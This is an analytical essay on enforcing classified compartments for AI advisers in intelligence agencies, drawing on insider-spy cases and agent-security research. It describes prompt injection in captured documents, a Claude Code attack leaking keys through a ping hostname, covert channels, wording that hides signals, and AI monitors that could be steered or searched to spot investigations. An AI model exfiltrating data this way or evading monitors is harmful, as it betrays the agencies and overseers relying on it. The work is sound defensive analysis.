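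The network also lacked user activity monitoring, which records and analyzes what each user does. As a result, the task force could only estimate that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The CIA learned of the theft a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it. The task force wrote that if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known.

Yet the network had passed its certification and met every CIA requirement of the time. The requirements for "mission systems", which individual units built for their own work, were weaker than those for the main office network. The agency's regular security reviews of privileged users also excluded those on mission systems. Agencies now adopting AI face a similar risk, because an urgent new tool run by a single unit is the sort of system that gets an exemption, and official authorization shows only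 that it met the rules in force.

The thief was Joshua Schulte, a developer with administrator rights. His managers revoked some of those rights after a workplace dispute, but he still had another way in, which he used to restore his access and copy the backups. A jury convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years for this and other crimes.

The same theft provides some of the best evidence that compartments work. The network also had a better-protected "Gold" folder with the final versions of the tools. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks never got it. WikiLeaks was releasing older code when Gold held newer versions that were easier to exploit, which it presumably would have preferred. The folder's size, several terabytes, also made it harder to take, so the protection may not be the only reason it apparently wasn't stolen. The task force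 recommended strict need-to-know for such tools and separation of the people and knowledge behind them.

An AI adviser also has support staff, including the engineers who maintain it and the contractors who host it. They may be able to read questions, retrieved documents and saved answers from every office that uses it. Those copies need as much protection as the originals, but Vault 7 suggests they may not get it, because WikiLeaks's material came from a code store and a collaboration site where people worked on the tools.

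An AI can also be the administrator. Pistillo and colleagues cite reports that the NSA uses limited-release models to scan systems for exploitable weaknesses, and a model that knows where those are may not need an administrator's password to get in. An agency can't hire a different administrator for every server, but it can run a separate copy of a model for each one, with an account that works nowhere else. Agencies will be tempted to use one agent with one powerful account instead, because that is much easier to set up. The two-person rule is harder to apply to AI, because an official who must approve thousands of an agent's actions a day will soon stop reading them.

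### Warnings seen but not acted on

Jack Teixeira was on the support staff of an Air National Guard intelligence wing on Cape Cod, where he maintained computer networks. He had a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence because those networks carried it. In 2022 he began posting classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, for friends on the chat service Discord. He continued for more than a year, until the documents spread to public sites and the FBI arrested him in April 2023.

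Teixeira's colleagues saw him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022, and in October his supervisors told him to stop his "deep dives" into it. In January 2023 someone again saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit following unauthorized disclosure*, people in his unit and chain of command knew of as many as four such incidents. A few who knew more deliberately withheld details because they feared that security officials would overreact. The Air Force believes the leaks would have ended months earlier if any of them had come forward.

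The investigation also found that people had confused access to a classified system with a need to know what was on it. The same mistake is easy to make with an AI adviser, because it has to be on the network to be useful there.

The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, relieved the wing's commander and gave the intelligence group's mission to other units, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). MeriTalk's *Air Force Details Data Access Reforms in Discord Leak Report* noted that the service also set out steps to tighten access to classified data. Teixeira pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years.

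Hanssen's colleagues had seen even more. He disclosed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was debriefing, and co-workers informally tried to limit what he could see, but nobody documented the breach. Later, FBI computer specialists caught him trying to install password-breaking software. He said he needed it to connect a colour printer, and he suffered no consequences. None of this reached his personnel or security file, so whoever dealt with the next incident had no record of the earlier ones.

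Ana Montes showed far fewer signs of spying. Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department, and a year later she joined the DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence service. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005) reports that she spied for more than 16 years. She memorized what she read at work and typed it up at home, which no bag search or download alarm could have caught. She also passed a polygraph.

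In 1996 a colleague reported a suspicion about Ana Montes to a DIA security officer. The officer interviewed her, found no firm evidence and set the matter aside. Four years later, when he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington, he remembered the interview. The FBI arrested Montes in September 2001, and a court sentenced her to 25 years.

Tighter compartments would have done little to protect most of what Ana Montes gave away, because a Cuba analyst needs access to American secrets about Cuba. Compartments can only limit such a person to one subject. Even that requires knowing who has access to what, and four years after her arrest the Pentagon was still building a central registry of people admitted to special access programs. The inspector general recommended finishing the registry and changing polygraph rules. An agency that admits AI systems to compartments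 will need a similar registry for them.

Montes was also very good at her job. George Tenet, then the deputy director of central intelligence, presented her with a certificate of distinction. Her performance was poor evidence of whose interests she served, and the same is true of an AI adviser's accuracy on ordinary work.

For an AI adviser, the warnings would include a bad safety test result, a strange pattern of searches, or a user's complaint that an answer contained something it shouldn't have. Investigators would have fewer of their usual clues, because a model has no debts, drinking problem or unexplained trips abroad. It also doesn't need a grievance to misbehave, as the leaks in Anthropic's 2025 experiment showed.

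An agency can, however, put a model through thousands of staged temptations before giving it any access, which nobody could have done with Montes. The results are less reassuring if the model can recognize a test. The agency also learns much more from a model's failure than from one analyst's lapse, because every office using that model has the same weights.

Acting on a warning would be much harder with an AI. Suspending Teixeira would have removed one junior technician from his unit, while suspending the main model on GenAI.mil would disrupt work across the Defense Department. Airmen kept quiet about a colleague because they feared an overreaction, and people who rely on an AI adviser every day have a stronger reason to keep quiet about it. Agencies therefore need smaller responses that they can use quickly, such as blocking the model's access to one document collection while someone investigates.

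### Watchers who were themselves insiders

Some insiders helped run the safeguards that should have caught them. Hanssen spent most of his career in counterintelligence against the Soviets. He regularly searched the FBI's case system for his own name and address to see whether he was under investigation. In the early 1990s he broke into colleagues' computers, grew nervous, and reported the break-in to his managers, who believed his claim that he had done it to demonstrate poor security.

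Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the DIA's Insider Threat Division, where his work involved monitoring the agency's systems for the kind of conduct he later admitted to (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case*). In early 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government to offer classified information, saying he objected to the Trump administration. The Washington Post identified the country as Germany, according to the trade site ClearanceJobs.

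That government told the United States. ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* recounts that Laatsch had attached photographs of his official identity cards with his name and face blacked out, but other details on one card identified him. An FBI agent then posed as the country's representative. Laatsch copied documents by hand at his desk, hid the notes in his socks and lunch box, and left nine typed-up documents on a thumb drive in a park. He later transferred more than 20 others electronically. The FBI controlled both deliveries, so no foreign government received the material. The FBI arrested him on 29 May 2025. He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 and faces up to life in prison when a judge sentences him on 27 January 2027.

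Laatsch told the undercover agent that colleagues would struggle to open a case on him in secret because they would first have to change his permissions, and he would notice. He was wrong, but only because the investigation started outside his agency. The FBI was already investigating him when he began copying, so the case doesn't prove that the DIA's own monitoring would have missed him. But the DIA would have found it difficult to catch him. Nextgov's *From trusted insider to threat* (2025), an opinion article, argues that fixed rules often fail to spot unusual behaviour in a privileged role like his, and recommends that agencies compare users with their own past behaviour. The DIA has said little in public about what it changed afterwards.

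Ordinary controls did at least slow him down. Each document took him 40 to 60 minutes to copy. At that rate, copying the cables Manning leaked would have taken about a century of full-time work. Slow copying offers little protection with an AI adviser, because its answers are already typed.

Agencies will want AI to do some of the monitoring, because no human staff could read everything that millions of users and their advisers produce. An AI monitor could become an insider like Laatsch. It would read the most sensitive logs in the agency, and anyone who could steer it would know which investigations were open and could make it overlook one. An ordinary adviser that could search the monitoring records could likewise find out that it was under investigation, as Hanssen hoped to do by searching for his own name.

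A human monitor who turns disloyal usually does so alone, and a colleague may notice. But if an AI adviser and its monitor run on the same model, a flaw or hidden loyalty in one is probably in the other too. Using a different developer's model as the monitor and having people check a sample of the monitor's decisions would both help.

An agency can keep the details of its monitoring out of an AI adviser's training data and context, as long as it also keeps them out of any files the adviser can search. Agencies didn't have this advantage over Laatsch, who understood the monitoring because he helped to run it.

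## The rules of compartmented access, applied to an AI

Manning and Hanssen could read far more than their work required because the computers they used checked too little. In the early 1970s, two researchers at MITRE, an American research organization, had already written rules for such checks for the US Air Force. The rules compare security labels and ignore a program's purpose and usual behavior. This suits AI advisers because an agency can't easily establish whose interests a model serves.

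### Reading and writing

The rules compare labels by dominance. A label with level L₁ and compartments C₁ dominates one with level L₂ and compartments C₂ if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments:

(L₁, C₁) dominates (L₂, C₂) when L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂.

With some pairs of labels, such as (Top Secret, {Iraq}) and (Secret, {China}), neither dominates the other.

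Under the rule for reading in Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), a program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's. They proved that a system stays secure if it starts out secure, never changes its labels and checks this rule before every new access. They noted that rules that never let users read anything could also meet these conditions, so the proof doesn't guarantee a useful system.

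The rule for writing works in the opposite direction. A program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's, so information can move up but not down. Bell (1974), in a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, explained that a program able to read a highly classified file and write to a less classified one might copy material from the first into the second. The second file's label would then be wrong, and the system could no longer control who saw the copied material. The rule prevents this by never allowing a program both kinds of access at once.

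*Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) illustrates the danger with three users. Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick is loyal to Tom, but he uses a text editor that Harry supplied, and the editor secretly copies the file to a place where Harry can read it. If Tom's file is Secret and Harry has no clearance, the two rules prevent the leak, because a program that can read Secret files can't write unclassified ones. The rules would not help if Harry also had a Secret clearance.

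An AI adviser with a secret loyalty would be much like Harry's editor. The write rule limits where such a model can send a secret, even if nobody discovers the loyalty.

### The Iraq analyst

Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the AI company Unstructured, gave an example of the problem in an interview with German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. An analyst of Iraq has no need to read reports from covert assets (secret human sources) on Chinese military technology. But if the analyst's AI assistant knows everything the agency knows, the analyst could ask it for the assets' real names.

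Suppose the assistant reads one report on Iraq and one on the Chinese assets. The labels below are invented:

| | Level | Compartments |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq report | Secret | Iraq |
| Report on Chinese assets | Top Secret | China |
| Assistant's context after reading both | Top Secret | Iraq, China |
| Iraq analyst's clearance | Top Secret | Iraq |

Combined information takes the higher of the two levels and all of the compartments. The analyst's label doesn't dominate the combined label because it lacks the China compartment. The assistant therefore may not send the analyst anything it writes from that context, even a summary of the Iraq report, which the analyst could have opened directly. A colleague admitted only to the China compartment may not receive the summary either.

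It is hard to see how a looser rule could be safe, though this one seems excessive. A language model processes everything in its context together, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, treats separating the influence of different inputs as an unsolved research problem. Even if the summary never mentioned China, it could reveal something. For example, the assistant might leave out a claim in the Iraq report because the Chinese assets had contradicted it.

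A human official who had read both reports could still write a memo for the Iraq analyst. As Sandhu explains, the write rule applies to programs and not to people, whom agencies trust to leave the secrets out. Giving an AI adviser the same exemption would be a mistake for now, even though it writes more like an official than like a 1970s program. The exemption depends on trust that agencies build through vetting and back with the threat of prison.

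The context's label can only rise as the assistant reads more, so after a day of research very few people might be allowed to see its answers. Sandhu describes a set of labels, based on military practice, that used only 21 of the 1,024 possible combinations of four levels and eight projects. An assistant that combined files freely would soon produce labels that no official's clearance covered. Some of the most sensitive systems already have a top label that nobody has clearance for.

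Under Bell's version of the rules, a program has a current level, which may be lower than its full clearance, and it can reduce that level after closing the more sensitive files. For a language model, the operator also has to clear the context. The order of work matters too, because if the assistant finishes the Iraq summary before it opens the report on Chinese assets, the summary carries only the Iraq report's label and can go to the analyst. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes software that tracks such labels automatically.

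### Whose clearance counts

As Sandhu describes it, every running program acts for exactly one person and can have no higher clearance than that person. Users can also choose a lower level, so someone with a Top Secret clearance can run a program at Secret. An AI adviser complicates this if it has its own account, with a set of permissions that no single user has.

Suppose that an official has a Top Secret clearance and belongs to the Iraq and Nuclear compartments. The agency has approved its AI adviser for material up to Secret in the Iraq and China compartments, perhaps because the company hosting it has no approval for anything higher. The adviser's access could follow any of three policies:

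| Policy | What the adviser can read for this official | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's access | Top Secret; Iraq, Nuclear | Puts material into a system not approved for it |
| The AI's own access | Secret; Iraq, China | Gives the official China material |
| The overlap | Secret; Iraq | Blocks some legitimate requests |

The overlap uses the lower of the two levels and only the compartments the official and the adviser share. No other policy here stays within both limits, so agencies should probably make it the default. The main drawback is that the adviser can't help with the Nuclear files, though the official can still open them personally.

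This arrangement could be called a delegated clearance. The AI gets part of an official's access to do a task for that official, and loses it when the task ends. It has no standing right to read anything. An agent that works overnight must also act on behalf of a named official, and should stop if that person loses access. If it hands part of the work to a second agent, the second should get no more access than the first had.

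The official who asks the question may not be the only person who reads the answer. If the adviser drafts a briefing for a meeting of ten people, each person's label must dominate the draft's label, however much access the requester has.

Even the overlap can allow far more access than a task needs. A senior official who belongs to dozens of compartments might want help planning a trip. Need-to-know would limit the adviser to what the trip requires, but a computer has to work out what that is. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why this is difficult. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. Users give an agent tasks in ordinary language and change them along the way, and nobody yet has a reliable way to turn such requests into exact permissions. The paper still insists that nothing the agent reads from outside may expand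 what it is allowed to do.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. According to a University of Texas lecture, also called *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler had permission to write to the billing file, where it recorded how much computer time people used, but customers did not. Customers could choose where the compiler saved its debugging notes, though, and if a customer named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it, because the computer checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write there.

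The compiler was a deputy with two sources of authority, its own and the customer's, and it used the wrong one. An AI adviser that searches files through its own broad-access account can make the same error. When the Iraq analyst asks for the names of the Chinese assets, the adviser requests the file under its own account, which has permission, and the document store returns it. The analyst needs no technical skill and may not realize the answer is off limits.

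An outsider can also confuse an AI deputy through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the model will read. The Record gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling an AI screener to approve the applicant for interview. Intelligence agencies are especially exposed because much of their work is collecting documents from adversaries, who could plant instructions in them.

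Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy". According to NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, developers try to teach models to tell instructions from data, but the technology itself does not separate the two.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A customer would have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, and no customer had one. Traditional fixes for confused deputies can still work for fetching documents, although The Record reports that they don't apply to language models. If the document store checks that both the user and the adviser are allowed to see each requested file, it won't open the China file for the Iraq analyst, whatever the model requests. The check works because it happens outside the model, as *Agent Security is a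 Systems Problem* recommends.

The overlap is less useful when an attacker wants something the analyst is allowed to do. If hidden text in a captured document told the adviser to email an Iraq report to a stranger, the write rule would block the email because the stranger has no clearance. But neither rule would stop the adviser from sending a misleading summary to another Iraq analyst. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes an NCSC official as saying that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". That risk is mostly bad advice when an adviser can only show text to one official, but it is considerably worse when an agent can delete files or send orders.

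### Rival offices

Under Bell and LaPadula's rules, an adviser with the right label may read the files of two offices that are investigating or competing with each other. Financial firms have a different rule for such conflicts, which Brewer and Nash formalized in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989).

Chinese Wall access rules sort companies into groups of competitors. A new analyst may read any company's files, but after reading one oil company's files, the analyst can never read another's. The analyst may still read the files of one bank. What people may read therefore depends on what they have already read. To cover every company, a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in the largest group of competitors, and more if several analysts choose the same company.

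Writing needs a rule too. Suppose one analyst reads the files of Oil Company A and a bank, and another reads those of Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first analyst copies oil secrets into the bank's files, the second can read them. Brewer and Nash therefore let people write to a company's files only if they can't read any other company's confidential files. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that this rule greatly restricts write access. That would be a serious problem for an AI adviser, whose work is mostly writing, because after reading the files of two unrelated offices it couldn't write to either.

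However, the rule would suit the earlier example of an adviser that serves both an inspector general and the weapons program under investigation. Once the adviser had read the investigators' files, it could not open the program's.

An agency would have to decide whose reading history counts. The history should belong to the context and any shared memory or logs, because these carry information between offices. If the agency counted the history of the model as a whole, the first office to use the model would permanently shut out its rivals, which makes little sense. A copy without any earlier context, shared memory or logs is like a newly hired analyst. A bank has to pay for another analyst for each competing client, while an agency can start another copy of the model at very little cost.

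The agency must also track what each official reads across all AI sessions. Brewer and Nash warned against keeping a separate history for each combination of person and program, because someone could then read two rivals' files by using two programs. An official with two separate AI sessions could do the same, and then carry information from one session to the other.

Brewer and Nash argued that Bell and LaPadula's model could not properly express their policy, partly because it did not record what a person had read. Sandhu expressed the policy with labels. Each user starts with an empty label that grows with every company whose files they read, and the system refuses any access that would put two competitors on the same label. An agency could therefore probably enforce both policies with much the same software.

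Still, the Chinese Wall is a poor general rule for government. Offices that disagree often have a duty to share information, and an official who compares two rival bids for a contract has to read both. Brewer and Nash allow comparisons using sanitized data, with anything that identifies the company removed. That may work for banks, but a weapons program is hard to disguise. Free choice also creates a practical problem, because an adviser that searched widely could commit itself to one side of every conflict within minutes, based only on which files came up first. It would be better for a manager to assign each copy to an office before it reads anything, and to apply the rule only between real adversaries, such as investigators and the people they investigate.

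### Bad advice, exemptions and hidden signals

None of these rules was designed to make advice good. Bell and LaPadula's rules let a Top Secret adviser read lies on an unclassified web page and repeat them in a Top Secret briefing, because they allow information to move to higher classification levels. They also let an unclassified program overwrite a Secret file, so some systems allow programs to write only at their own level.

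Biba, another MITRE researcher, proposed rules for integrity, meaning protection against improper changes, that mirror those for secrecy. In the version Sandhu describes, a program may read only from sources at least as trustworthy as itself and write only to files no more trustworthy than itself. These rules would keep the web page out of the briefing, but they would also keep out most intelligence, since analysts spend much of their time on sources who may be lying. An adviser that read only reliable documents could also still slant its summary of them, and comparing labels would not detect this.

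The rules also need exceptions, because somebody has to be able to take a Top Secret report and produce a Secret version of it. Bell let "trusted" programs ignore the write rule, but only if someone had shown that they would never mix information of different levels in the way the rule is meant to prevent. Sandhu describes a design for a commercial data centre in which the system management programs also needed an exemption.

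An AI adviser would be very useful as a trusted program, because it could write the Iraq analyst's summary after reading both reports. But nobody can yet demonstrate that a language model will never mix them. Tests can show only that it rarely does, whereas Bell and LaPadula wanted "absolute rather than probabilistic determinacy". Agencies should give such exemptions to people, or to simple programs that engineers can check completely, such as one that releases only a date or a yes-or-no answer. Agencies still need to watch the people they exempt, as the Snowden and Schulte cases showed.

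Programs can also communicate without writing to a file. In one of Sandhu's examples, a Secret program takes up a large amount of a computer's memory and then releases it. An unclassified program monitors how much memory is free and reads the changes as a code. Security researchers call this a covert channel, and Bell and LaPadula's rules don't address it. Sandhu wrote that such channels could carry several million bits per second if nobody had tried to limit them, and that closing them often slowed the computer considerably.

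AI agents have already leaked secrets through channels that their developers overlooked. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack in which attackers hid instructions in a code file, telling Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to read confidential keys. The agent then ran "ping", a command that tests whether another computer is reachable. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for ping. Ping looks up a computer's address by name before contacting it, and the attackers had the agent leak the stolen data by putting it in that name.

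A language model can also hide a signal in its wording, which a human reviewer is unlikely to notice. An official could read a summary, find nothing about China in it and release it to the Iraq analyst, even though its wording encodes information about China. This matters little if everyone who sees the answer has clearance for the whole context.

Even a refusal can reveal information. If the adviser declines to discuss one Chinese ministry with the Iraq analyst but says it has found nothing on the others, the analyst can guess where the agency has a source. The safest adviser for this analyst is one that can't search the China files, because it will give the same answer about every ministry.

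## Enforcing compartments in what an AI retrieves and reads

Most AI advisers get documents through retrieval, in which software searches a document store and places the passages it finds in the model's context. An agency can therefore use ordinary software to enforce compartments before the model reads anything. If the Iraq analyst's adviser never receives a passage about the Chinese assets, it can't reveal them unless information about them is already in its weights.

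### One question, step by step

Suppose the analyst asks which militia commanders changed sides last month. The system first checks the analyst's login, looks up their current clearance and compartments, and attaches these to the question for every later step. If it misidentifies the analyst, all the later checks apply someone else's permissions. If its records are out of date, an analyst who left a compartment on Friday may still be able to search it on Monday.

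Next, a filter compares each document's label with the access that the analyst and the adviser share, and removes any document outside that access. If the filter fails, the adviser can quote the China report to the analyst word for word. The filter should run before the search. Some systems search everything and then discard the forbidden results, but the number of results or a delay can reveal that a hidden document exists.

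The search covers only the documents that remain. Search software usually splits documents into short passages and stores an embedding of each one, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the software drops a document's label when splitting it, a paragraph from a Top Secret report can look unmarked. Embeddings need labels too, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct much of the original text from an embedding.

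The system then places the most relevant passages, with their labels, in the model's context. Prompt injection becomes a danger at this point, because the filter will let through a captured document containing hidden instructions if the analyst is entitled to read it. A bug at this step could also mix in passages left over from another user's question.

When the AI adviser writes an answer, it should have only material that the analyst is allowed to read. Even with this restriction, the answer can be wrong or slanted. If the adviser can also send messages, the system needs a separate check on who receives them.

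Software marks the answer with the combined label of everything in the context. Without a marking, the analyst might paste a Secret sentence into an unclassified email. Agencies shouldn't leave the marking to the model, which might omit a compartment that a few lines of code would always include.

Finally, the system deletes the session. If the deletion fails, the adviser may repeat Secret passages to its next user, or support staff may find them in an ordinary log. Investigators need some record of what the adviser did, so the agency has to keep a log, but it can give that log the same label as the answer. Memory that carries over between sessions is a deliberate exception to deletion.

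### Tracking labels through an agent's work

That sequence may be enough for an adviser that answers one question at a time. An agent decides what to open next as it works, and it can send or change things, so it needs checks throughout. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, software that performs these checks.

FIDES attaches a label to each piece of data when a tool, such as an email search, returns it to the agent. One part of the label lists who may read the data, which for an email might be the sender and recipients. The other part records whether an outsider could have tampered with the data. When the agent combines data, only people on every list may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one report, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The result is also marked untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted.

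Before the agent uses a tool, an ordinary program outside the model checks these labels against two rules. The agent may send data only to people on that data's list of readers, and it may take a consequential action, such as moving money, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. If a captured document tricks the model into trying to email a report to someone not on the report's list, the program blocks the email.

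If these rules were applied simply, an agent that had read one captured document could take no consequential action for the rest of the session, because everything in its context would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in a named container and shows the main model only the name. The main model can pass the container along unopened or have a second model, which has no tools, summarize the contents into another container. It can also send the second model a yes-or-no question, since a one-word answer is too short to carry an instruction.

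Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings. They paired each task with every attack in the same setting and used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Without the label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, no attack succeeded against either agent.

The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. These are the percentages of tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

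| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged equally across the four settings, completion fell from 84% to 42% with checks alone, and hiding text raised it only to 50%. Some of the loss occurred because GPT-4o had trouble with the containers. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Current models are much better still, so that part of the loss has probably shrunk. But a better model can't recover all of the banking tasks, because many of them required the agent to follow instructions it read in a file, which the rules prohibit.

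These losses are a poor guide to how much an agency would lose by using compartments. They came mostly from distrust of sources, and the researchers never tested the effect of hiding text based on its secrecy label. An intelligence agency would often face both problems, since it collects documents from adversaries and then restricts who may read them.

Several systems from 2026 try to reduce how much these controls hinder the agent. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, which extends FIDES by telling the agent the rules and labels in advance so that it can plan around them. Before opening a container, the agent must explain why it needs to and what it will do next. With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of the AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 35.5% for a basic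 agent with checks.

Prudentia also lets a user vouch once for an untrusted document, such as an email listing ten tasks, instead of approving each action separately. This would be unwise with a captured document, because the user would also be vouching for any instructions hidden in it. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately provided no such shortcut for lowering secrecy labels, because whether to release private information depends too much on the situation.

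They do allow one exception. If nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, it may send data to people who aren't on the list of readers, on the assumption that the user intended it. An agency should remove this exception because the user's intention doesn't give the recipient a clearance.

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends label tracking to agents that type commands, where one short command can read hundreds of files. The software runs each command in a closed environment and records what it actually reads. It holds back file changes and blocks forbidden network requests until the labels permit them or a person approves. On 17 office-style tasks, this cut approvals per completed task by a factor of 5.8 compared with a loosely restricted environment, but lowered the completion rate by 7.9 percentage points.

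Asking users for fewer approvals makes the remaining ones more useful. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Kim and colleagues also tested 19 attacks, and none succeeded, even when the attacker could dictate everything the model wrote after reading the hostile text. That condition comes closest, of all these experiments, to an adviser with a secret loyalty.

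*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a stricter design, in which the agent writes a complete plan before it uses any tool and never sees the results. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but switching on the label checks cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. In a version where later tasks reused stored results, 0.2% of attacks succeeded and completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. The design might suit routine paperwork, but analysts often don't know what to look for until they have read something.

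None of these systems controls everything that an observer could infer. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES tracks data but not what the agent's choice of actions reveals. If an agent requests satellite images of a shipyard right after it reads a secret report, whoever handles the request can guess what the report was about. FIDES also normally treats an answer to the user as harmless. In an agency, the user may be the person who lacks the compartment, so the program needs to check answers as well as actions, which Costa and colleagues say their design permits.

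### Why labels only accumulate

Nobody can yet reliably tell which inputs shaped a language model's words, so label-tracking software has to treat every sentence as influenced by every document in the context. If an adviser reads one report on China along with thirty on Iraq, everything it writes afterwards goes into both compartments.

The problem can spread beyond one session. If the agency files the adviser's summary in its document store with that combined label, and another adviser later retrieves it along with reports on Syria, the second adviser's summary will belong to three compartments. After a year of this, much of the store could have labels for secrets that the documents don't contain. Dropping the labels when the adviser saves a file would be worse, because it would remove the protection from real secrets. FLOWSH keeps labels on saved files for this reason.

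One proposed remedy is to identify the documents that seem to have shaped an answer and have the model rewrite the answer from those alone. Costa and colleagues report that this method, which several of them had helped to develop, produces answers of similar quality with less restrictive labels, though they did not build it into FIDES. It could work well for the Iraq analyst if the China report was irrelevant, because the second draft would be just as good without the report and the analyst could read that draft. But the method doesn't help if the China report changed the conclusion. It also leaks a little information, because the software selects which documents to leave out after processing all of them.

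Other researchers estimate each document's influence from the model's internal workings, or ask another model to judge it. This avoids some unnecessary labels, but it provides an estimate instead of a guarantee. An agency might accept an estimate when deciding which summaries a person should review for release, but not as the only protection for a human source.

Another option is to restrict the form an answer can take. FIDES can treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than a paragraph from the same document because the answer can carry so little information. This works better against hidden instructions than for protecting secrets. A one-word answer to "Does the agency have a source in this ministry?" could get someone killed. If the agent may ask repeatedly, twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one possibility out of a million.

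The most dependable remedy is for the AI adviser to open fewer documents, much as agencies already give an analyst one folder instead of the whole registry. Doing this well requires knowing in advance which documents matter, and people often use an AI to search because they don't know.

### Asking the model to guard the files

Some developers avoid much of this by telling the model who the user is and what that person may see, and instructing it to refuse everything else. This takes little work to set up, and the model can take into account things that labels don't cover, such as whether a request relates to the user's job.

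The model will sometimes fail to deny unauthorized access. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that if a model correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%. Even without attackers, if each of 2 million users made one forbidden request a week, a 1% failure rate would mean 20,000 leaks a week.

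In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) measured how well models enforce permissions. For each of 233 databases, they invented four roles, ranging from full access to almost none. Given a question, the user's role and the access rules, the model had to write a database query if the role allowed one and refuse otherwise. For example, if a clerk could see employees' names but not their salaries, the model should refuse a request for the average salary.

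The researchers compared three set-ups. In the first, a single model decided and answered in one step. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the rules. The third used models trained on examples of correct decisions. The researchers scored refusals from 0 to 1, counting as errors both forbidden requests that got through and legitimate ones that the model refused. On the simpler set of databases, without worked examples in the prompt, single models scored between 0.60 and 0.83, and adding the second model raised the scores to about 0.87 or 0.88. The best of the trained models scored 0.93 on those databases, but only 0.66 on databases unlike those in its training.

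All the set-ups did worse as the access rules grew longer. Klisura and colleagues report these leak rates, meaning forbidden requests that the system allowed:

| Set-up | Short rules | Medium rules | Long rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model (GPT-4o-mini) | 12.8% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| Writer and checker (both GPT-4o-mini) | 5.5% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| Trained model (Mistral 7B) | 8.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

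The exact rates are doubtful because the researchers also report that the writer and checker refused 97% of forbidden requests under long rules, which is hard to reconcile with a 33% leak rate. But the same pair's refusal scores fell from 0.90 to 0.69, which also shows that long rules made the system perform worse. The long rules averaged about 23,000 characters, and a large agency's could easily be longer.

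The models in this study were small and are now old, so a current one would probably make far fewer mistakes. One of them, Mistral 7B, sometimes replied "Access Denied" and then wrote out the forbidden query anyway. The researchers graded the models with a simple program that compared the tables and columns in each query with the role's permissions. An agency that can write down its rules this precisely can run that program itself and doesn't need a model, even a current one, to check permissions.

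Careful instructions also fail when a model doesn't recognize that they apply. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, examined a detailed prompt that told a model to verify anyone who requested private information and to get the owner's consent. The model leaked only 1.9% to 3.0% of protected items under the attacks the prompt's designers had found. It leaked 43.8% to 75.6% when Shim and colleagues disguised the requests so that it did not recognize them as requests for information.

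They then built FLOWSEAL, which checks everything the agent tries to write or share, whether or not the model detects a problem. Leaks fell to between 0% and 3.3% across their tests. The agent still completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% of the best rival defence. FLOWSEAL uses a language model to compare outgoing text with the protected records, but that model isn't given the conversation, so the requester's arguments can't reach it.

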